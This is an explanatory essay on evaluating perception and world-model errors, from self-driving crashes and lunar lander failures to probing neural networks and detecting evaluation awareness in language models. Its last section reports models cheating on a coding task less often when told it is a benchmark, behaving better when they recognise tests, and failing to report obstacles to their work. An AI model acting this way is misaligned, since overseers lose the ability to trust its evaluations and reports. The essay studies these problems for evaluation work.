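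Engineers call a test *open-loop* if the system's actions do not affect what it senses next, and *closed-loop* if they do. Replay is open-loop, so it can overstate or understate the effect of an error. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a car in a closed-loop test can compensate for an error by replanning, while *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that small errors can build up when a machine acts repeatedly on its own predictions. A simulator allows closed-loop testing, but its pedestrians behave only as programmed. Tests on a track are more convincing. The British firm Thatcham Research restaged the Tempe crash with the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car's standard emergency braking either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

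Evaluators should also replay ordinary trips. Engineers who have studied a crash can easily write software that brakes in that crash, but that software may also brake for plastic bags. Uber told the board that false alarms had not increased after it stopped suppressing braking, but by then its cars were driving no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

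### Two crashes on the Moon

In April 2023 a lander built by the Japanese company ispace crashed on the Moon after its software rejected correct altitude readings. According to ispace (2023), the lander slowed to under 1 metre per second in an upright position, as planned, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the ground when its software estimated its altitude as zero. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

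The trouble began when the lander flew over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude rose sharply. Moon Monday, a newsletter about lunar exploration, reports from the company's briefing that the laser rangefinder's reading was correct. To protect the lander against a faulty sensor, a filter discarded any reading too far from the software's own altitude estimate. The software classed the rangefinder as faulty and ignored its readings from then on, so the rangefinder could no longer correct the estimate.

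The comparisons make this fault quick to find. The sensor was right but the world model was wrong, so the error arose in perception, where the filter sits. The later stages acted correctly for a lander at zero altitude. Someone who saw only the slow descent and the empty tank might have suspected the engines.

A large gap between a reading and an estimate can mean that either one is wrong, but the filter treated it only as a sign that the reading was wrong. The Patriot's range gate had a similar weakness, because it ignored radar returns outside a window that the computer had put in the wrong place. To test for this weakness in any system that checks its sensors against its own predictions, an evaluator can feed it correct readings that differ sharply from its estimate and see whether it recovers.

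The company traced the oversight to its decision to change the landing site after its critical design review in February 2021. Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* says ispace found the new site, Atlas crater, more interesting. The company ran many landing simulations but admits they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The landing site was an initial setting, and changing it made earlier tests less relevant even where the software had stayed the same.

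The company's next lander also crashed, in June 2025, and it too lacked good altitude data near the ground. This time ispace (2025) found nothing wrong with the guidance software. The rangefinder had produced valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down enough. The company thinks the device probably deteriorated in flight or never performed as well as expected. *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that officials stressed that the two crashes had different causes despite their superficial likeness, and said the software fixes from the first mission had worked. The first lander therefore needed a repair to its software, and the second needed a better rangefinder. The second crash also suggests that the filter's designers had been right to worry about faulty sensors, so simply removing the filter would have been a poor repair.

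### Scoring the errors that change decisions

Every world model contains errors, and an evaluator needs to know which ones affect the system's decisions. Suppose a car's object list misplaces a parked van behind the car by 3 metres and a pedestrian ahead by half a metre. Measured by squared distance, the van's error is 36 times larger. To find out which error affects the plan, the evaluator corrects one entry at a time and runs the planner again. If the plan changes only when the pedestrian's position is corrected, that error deserves attention first.

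Self-driving car researchers have turned this idea into scores. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) measures how much a perception error changes the planner's expected utility for its options. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* estimates, without using a planner, how hard the error would make a car work to avoid a collision. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) shows that an attacker can find errors that barely lower standard perception scores but still make the planner break driving rules.

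For learned predictors, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, propose a measure called decision-relevant prediction error. At each predicted step it is

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ (predictedⱼ − actualⱼ)²

averaged over all steps. Each *j* is one value in the description of the world, and the weight *w*ⱼ is zero for values that don't affect the decision. With equal weights for every value, the formula gives ordinary total error.

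They tried it in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve values describing this world matter to the task, and the other six describe distractions. Two models had total errors within 1 per cent of each other, but an agent planning with one reached the goal 97 per cent of the time and with the other only 37 per cent. The first model's errors were all in the distractions. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success, compared with −0.84 for the new measure. (At −1, success would fall in perfect step as error rose.)

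The design partly explains this result. The planner never reads the distracting values, so errors in them could not have hurt it. Some models with low error on the new measure also failed. One learned model had trained on random actions and had rarely seen the agent pick up the key. Its average errors were small, but it failed to predict at pickup that the agent was now carrying the key, and the agent never reached the goal. Another had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven learned models but succeeded only 4 per cent of the time, because its predictions drifted into situations unlike its training data. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring errors at critical events separately. They also failed to estimate the weights from data, so an evaluator has to know in advance what matters.

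Which errors matter can change with the task. In a second version of the grid world, a colour that had been irrelevant in the first showed which of two goals was safe. Success with a model that had errors in that colour fell from 97 to 82 per cent, although the model had not changed. An evaluator should therefore keep the full list of errors as well as the weighted score, in case the system is given a new planner or a new task.

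Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, replaced parts of a prediction with the true values to find which errors matter for planning. They split the error into a part shared by all the actions under consideration and a part that differs between actions. Suppose three pushes would move a block 18, 20 and 22 centimetres. One model predicts 28, 30 and 32, so its whole error is shared. Another predicts 22, 20 and 18, so its error differs between pushes. The second model's mean squared error is about a ninth of the first's, but if the goal is to move the block as far as possible, a robot using the first model picks the best push and one using the second picks the worst. A shared error can also lead to a wrong choice. If the target is exactly 22 centimetres, the robot picks the worst push with either model.

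One study tested four kinds of model on four simulated robot tasks. The shared part was the larger one in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, correcting only the smaller part improved the ranking and choice of actions more than correcting only the larger part. In a separate study of a fifth model, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks, so there is no general rule about which part to correct first.

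The same method can separate a bad representation from bad prediction. On a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, the fifth model's ranking of actions had a correlation of 0.46 with their true quality. When the researchers replaced the model's predicted outcomes with its encoding of the real ones, the correlation rose to 0.98, so the fault was in prediction. On a task with a cube, the correlation stayed near zero even with the real outcomes, so the fault was in how the model represented the scene or measured distance to the goal. Finding the fault did not guarantee that it could be fixed. Min and colleagues carried out 72 training runs with various objectives, and some reduced the errors they targeted, but none of the new objectives produced a confirmed improvement in planning over ordinary training.

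### When the stages learn together

Replacing one stage's output with the correct value works best when the other stages do not depend on its mistakes. Suppose a car's distance estimator reads 10 per cent short, and the planner has learned from experience to brake when the reading falls to 27 metres. The real distance is then 30 metres, which is safe. If an engineer corrects the estimator, the planner will brake at a real distance of 27 metres, which is 3 metres later. The test then makes the car look worse, even though it corrected a real error.

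Retraining the planner can solve that problem, but not always. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) shows that improving one model can make the models that use its output perform worse, even after engineers retrain them. One of its examples is a system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images. An evaluator who has found a faulty stage should therefore test the repaired system as a whole before recommending the repair.

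Sometimes every component is partly at fault. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses a program that captioned a photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake". One component wrongly detected a blender. Another then wrote a sentence that was implausible even for the words it had received. No component behaved perfectly or made up for the others' mistakes, so the error can't be attributed to just one. It is more useful to find which repair would improve the most captions for the money, which engineers can do by correcting each component's output in turn over many photographs.

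A single network that turns camera images into steering commands may have no intermediate output that an evaluator can correct. The evaluator can still replay a drive with a pedestrian or a shadow edited out of the images. If the steering changes only when the shadow is removed, the shadow influenced the decision. But the evaluator can't tell from the steering alone whether the network mistook the shadow for an object or recognised it as a shadow and had still learned to steer away from it.

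## Reading a neural network's internal state, including whether it recognises a test

An evaluator has to examine a steering network's internal activity to find out whether the network mistook a shadow for an object. For each camera frame, every layer produces a long list of numbers, with no labels such as "pedestrian". A probe, like the ones that read the taxi's position, recovers one chosen fact from such a list.

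### Training a probe

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a driving network represents a pedestrian on a crossing.

1. Collect camera frames from many drives and label each one from ground truth, for example 10,000 frames with a pedestrian on the crossing and 10,000 without.
2. Run every frame through the network without changing its weights, and save the activity of one layer. Call this list of numbers *h*.
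3. Train the probe to predict the label from *h*. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. This gives a score, *w* · *h* + *b*, and a positive score means "pedestrian".
4. Test the probe on drives that it has not seen. Neighbouring frames from one drive are almost identical, so a random split of the frames would let the probe succeed by memorising them.
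5. Repeat this for other layers, for the raw pixels and for an untrained network of the same design.

A probe's accuracy means little without the comparisons in the last step. If only one frame in ten had a pedestrian, a probe that always output "no" would be right 90 per cent of the time. If the probe does as well on an untrained network as on the trained one, training did not produce the information the probe detected.

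High accuracy shows that the layer contains the information in a form this kind of probe can extract. This is a weak result if the probe is powerful. A probe as capable as a full image recogniser could find the pedestrian in the camera's raw pixels, so its success on a later layer would show only that the earlier layers had not lost the information.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe learned the task itself rather than reading the information from the model. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model called ELMo. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same probes to predict it. The language model could not have learned these random labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each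 word's label.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes score about equally well on the real task, but the small neural network could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3 per cent is poor evidence of what ELMo had learned. For the driving network, the evaluator could give each crossing in the city a random yes-or-no label and test whether the probe can predict the label from new frames of the same crossings. If it can, the probe may have learned which crossings are usually busy rather than whether anyone is on them now.

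### Readable facts and used facts

A network can encode information that has no effect on what it does. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) found that language models encode properties of sentences even when their task doesn't require them. A network can also encode correct information and still behave incorrectly. Probes found the right intersection in the Manhattan taxi network even when the network failed the same-state test.

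To find out whether a network uses a fact, the evaluator changes the internal activity and watches the behaviour. With a linear probe, this *intervention* can replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − 2(*w* · *h* + *b*) *w* / |*w*|²

which reverses the probe's score and leaves the rest of the activity alone. If the score was 3, which a standard probe would convert to a 95 per cent chance of a pedestrian, it becomes −3, or 5 per cent. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the car would have braked and now keeps its speed, something along that direction influenced the braking.

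The probe may not have isolated the pedestrian. If pedestrians in the training frames usually stood on striped crossings, the probe may have found a mixture of the two, and the braking may have changed because the intervention removed information about the stripes. The evaluator should also shift the activity by the same distance in random directions, because any large enough disturbance can alter the output. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is also hard to interpret, because the network may keep a second copy of the fact somewhere the intervention did not reach.

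### The Othello experiments

The best-known use of these methods involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of many squares, which a list of past moves does not give directly.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves. The lists represented each move as an arbitrary symbol and gave the network no information about the board or the rules. After training on about 20 million randomly generated games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. A second network, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible first moves, chose illegal moves in those games only 0.02 per cent of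 the time, which shows that the networks were not simply memorising games.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4 per cent of squares wrong. Probes with one hidden layer got the error rate down to 1.7 per cent, or about one wrong square per board on average. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

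The researchers altered the network's activity until the probe reported a different colour for one disc. They then compared the moves that the network favoured with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted both missing and illegal moves as errors. Without the intervention, the network averaged 2.68 errors, because its moves still fitted the original board. The intervention reduced this to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for a board that never occurs, so this is strong evidence that it was using the representation that the probe had found.

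The poor results of the linear probes had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) corrected this conclusion within a year. The earlier probes had been trained to read the wrong property. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe can read this with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

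The first linear probes failed because they were looking for a disc's colour, which is the product of two variables. Let *s* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when *s* × *t* is +1. A linear probe can add *s* and *t* but can't multiply them, while a probe with a hidden layer can. The more powerful probe had therefore been computing part of the answer itself, as Hewitt and Liang's argument would suggest. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's representation of the board by adding a vector to its activity, which worked about as well as the original, more elaborate intervention.

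Later work also weakened the idea that the network had a tidy model of the game. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a research post, argues that the network computes the board with many local rules, each for a particular pattern on a few squares. Li and colleagues had also measured a higher error rate, 9.4 per cent with their better probes, for a network trained on championship games. Networks of this kind later failed Vafa and colleagues' tests. An evaluator who fails to find a fact should therefore try describing it in other terms before concluding that the network lacks it.

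### Networks that drive and handle objects

Tas and Wagner (2025), in *Words in Motion*, applied both steps to networks that forecast the movement of other road users. They trained linear probes on several such networks and could read features such as speed, acceleration and direction of travel with high accuracy. They then took pairs of opposite features, such as low and high speed, and calculated the direction in the network's activity that leads from one to the other. Adding this direction while the network was running changed its forecasts accordingly, and the forecast paths remained physically feasible. If the car in the Tempe crash used a network to make its forecasts, an evaluator could apply the same method in that situation to see whether changing the pedestrian's represented speed would have changed her predicted path.

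Robot networks have been harder to interpret. OpenVLA is an open model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States and Integration into a Cognitive Architecture*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read facts about objects and about the arm's current action during simulated pick-and-place tasks, such as whether one object was on top of another or whether the arm was holding something. Accuracy was above 90 per cent in most layers, and the team connected the probes to a separate program that monitored the robot as it worked. They had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such order.

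These accuracies need a control task before anyone relies on them. A pick-and-place task goes through the same stages every time, so a probe that detects only how far the arm has got might still correctly indicate that the arm is holding the bowl. Runs in which the arm drops the bowl would show whether the probe detects holding or only progress through the task, and those are also the runs where an evaluator would most want a correct reading.

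Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tested whether a probe could recover predicted change, rather than present facts, from the network's activity. They measured change as the difference between the encodings of the scene at one moment and the next. The probe recovered this difference, and did so better than probes given only the network's input encoding, which suggests that the later layers had added information about what would happen next. The improvement was statistically significant, but that does not establish whether the prediction would be accurate enough to trust on any one movement.

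In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found directions inside two robot models, OpenVLA and π₀, that corresponded to ideas such as speed and direction of movement. Strengthening these directions during operation changed how the robots moved, both in simulation and on a physical arm. However, these ideas describe the robot's own movement, which is close to the model's output. A network may use its representation of "fast" but not an equally readable representation of a cup in the way, so evaluators need a separate intervention to test whether it uses each fact.

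### Turning activity into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so an evaluator who never thought of the shadow will not train a probe for shadows. For language models, researchers have therefore built tools that describe internal activity in words without anyone having to choose in advance what to look for.

The simplest of these tools produce single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic developed to show what a model represents at its middle layers. It uses a table of how a small change in each number at one layer would affect later activity. The researchers average this table over many positions in text and apply the average to the activity they want to read. Some positions give very noisy tables that spoil the average, so their improved version sorts the activity into clusters, calculates a table for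 each and mostly discards the bad ones. In their tests, this version was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, although they present this as an early result.

Another approach is to train a language model to interpret internal states. In December 2025 Anthropic described activation oracles, language models trained to answer ordinary questions about their own internal activity. The evaluator can ask anything but has to know what to ask, and a fluent answer may be wrong.

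*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the need for questions by training two copies of the model together. One copy writes a description of a list of internal numbers, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Both earn a higher reward the closer the rebuilt list is to the original. If the description leaves out something that affected the numbers, the second copy can't restore it, so training favours informative descriptions.

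However, the reward does not require a description to be true or even readable, as the paper acknowledges. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which an ordinary word stands for something else. A description can also contain a false detail without lowering the reward if the second copy has learned to ignore details of that kind. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that a sentence in the description is correct.

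The researchers checked the descriptions in three other ways. First, they tested whether the descriptions revealed things they could verify, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. The descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models they tried. Second, when a description suggested an explanation for some behaviour, they checked whether other interpretability tools and changes to the prompt supported it. Third, they had AI agents work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without, and some succeeded without seeing the model's training data.

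This last check is the most convincing because the right answer was known in advance. But a fault that somebody trained into a model may be easier to find than one that developed by itself, so success on this check does not give a detection rate for faults in general.

Such tools have become more useful as language models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can help within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains. Anthropic now monitors deployed models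 using tools that turn network activity into text, but Lindsey judges them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

A reading that finds a problem is also more informative than one that finds nothing. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". The evaluator can check an apparent problem by intervening or changing the prompt, but has nothing specific to check when the reading finds nothing.

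### When the system recognises the test

A language model's internal state can include recognition that the model is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The test itself may cause this awareness, so an evaluator can't treat it like the other hidden facts in a system. A nonexistent company, a suspiciously tidy folder or an unlikely opportunity to steal a password can reveal that a situation is artificial. The test then changes the state that the evaluator wanted to observe, as the first input to the three-state machine did, and the model might never enter the new state in ordinary use.

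Models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, which means it would give a random test a higher estimate than a random real case 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models recognised tests of agents more easily than tests in chat form.

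That study asked the models a direct question, so its results show what they could recognise but not what they would have noticed unprompted. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) instead reports that linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Like a probe trained on busy crossings, these probes may be detecting something else, because test prompts and real prompts also differ in length, layout and spelling. To rule this out, an evaluator can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the evidence that the situation is a test.

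Some models' outputs include remarks that they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often produced such remarks, and Anthropic's system card for the model (its technical report on capabilities and safety) reports them in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. Counting these remarks gives a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, because it may recognise one without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found unmentioned recognition of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the same distinction in its measurements, using "verbalized metagaming" only for cases where the model's written reasoning discusses how somebody will grade, reward or monitor it.

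### Does recognition change behaviour?

Recognising a test doesn't invalidate the result if the model would have acted the same way anyway. To measure the effect of recognition, researchers have to change whether the model recognises the test while keeping the rest of the test the same.

Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal representations associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in the company's test scenarios, though on average still less than other recent models. Some of its good results had therefore depended on recognising the tests. The work is the opening case study in Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, on how such methods can help with current models.

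The result has another possible explanation. The representation of "this is a test" may overlap with a more general one, such as "something here is suspicious", and weakening the general one may worsen the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this difficulty in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, because they knew in advance how their model should behave. They trained it to add type hints to its code when it recognised a test, but not in real use. Type hints are notes in a program about the kind of data each variable holds. They also taught the model that a particular cue always meant a test. They then added a vector to the model's internal activity to suppress this recognition, and it wrote code as it would in real use even when the cue was present. They had calculated the vector from the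 model before this training, which matters because an evaluator will not usually have an example of the hidden behaviour. However, type hints are harmless, and a model's reasons for behaving well in a test may be more closely connected to other things it has learned.

A much simpler experiment changes the prompt. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a programming task with a tempting way to cheat, and added one line at the start that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour:

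| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An evaluator who ran only the version with the added line would have found the newer model cheating about a fifth as often as it did without the line. The 34 per cent may also underestimate cheating in real use, because Fable 5.2 could have recognised some of the tests without being told. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and the author calls the findings very tentative. The added line may also have reminded the model to behave well. An evaluator could check this by testing a line of similar length that asks for honest work and doesn't mention a benchmark.

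The latest models recognise tests more often than their predecessors. According to Forkast, a trade publication, the evaluation company Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) says that it showed even more signs of evaluation awareness. The newer model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. In a review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because evaluations will tend to become more misleading as models improve. That seems a good reason to trust the scores less, but it doesn't show that the model behaves worse in real use, since nobody has published how much recognising tests affected its scores.

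Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring influence. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a second model scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached this level, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether those choices were better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

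An evaluator can put rough limits on the effect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of all transcripts and never in the 43 per cent where the recognition affected a choice. The rate in the other 57 per cent is then 1 / 0.57, or about 1.8 per cent. If the two groups of transcripts were otherwise alike, the audit would have understated the problem by less than half. But they probably differ, because the most tempting scenarios are often the least believable, so the model may recognise a test where it would otherwise have misbehaved most. To get a better estimate, the evaluator has to suppress the recognition in those same scenarios and run them again.

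### More realistic tests, real use and internal readings

Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognise. In January 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced a new version of Petri, an automated auditing tool, with 70 more scenarios and changes to make them more realistic. Building a test from a real project, with its actual files and history, removes many of the usual clues. But some situations, such as unguarded access to a power station, are unlikely enough to give an agent good reason to suspect a test, however well the evaluator presents them. It is also hard to know whether the changes have worked, because a model that mentions tests less often may still recognise them.

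Comparing a system's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in real use works even when the system recognises the test. For example, Volkswagen's diesel engines contained software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only then. Researchers at West Virginia University didn't need to know about the software to find that the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. They measured the exhaust with portable equipment while the cars were being driven. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the road emissions of nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

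Misbehaviour by an AI agent is hard to measure in real use, because the evaluator needs permission to read people's sessions and somebody has to decide which actions were wrong without a prepared answer. As a compromise, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. The model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. With so many tasks, even behaviour that occurs once in 18,000 independent tasks would very probably appear. But the tasks came from one company's engineers, and outside customers may give the model work that differs in ways that affect its behaviour. A simulation can also contain clues that it is a test.

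Internal readings can help to judge both methods. If a more realistic scenario reduces the model's remarks about tests but the internal signs of recognition stay the same, the extra realism has not solved the problem. Taking the same readings in real sessions would give a baseline for how often the model mistakes ordinary use for a test. An outside evaluator will usually need the developer's help, because the readings require access to the model's internal activity. The readings also have the same weaknesses as probes and text descriptions. If the tool finds no sign of recognition, the model may still represent it in a form that the tool can't read.

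An evaluator with limited time should start with the scenarios where a wrong result would matter most. Running each one with and without a clear statement that it is a test requires no access to the model's internals, and will reveal a model that, like Fable 5.2, behaves differently when told it is being tested. If the two results differ, or if readings of the internal state show recognition in both, the evaluator should then suppress the recognition and compare again, using random changes of the same size as a control. Failures don't need these checks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to report obstacles that it knew had blocked its work, and that finding holds whether or not the model recognised the tests.
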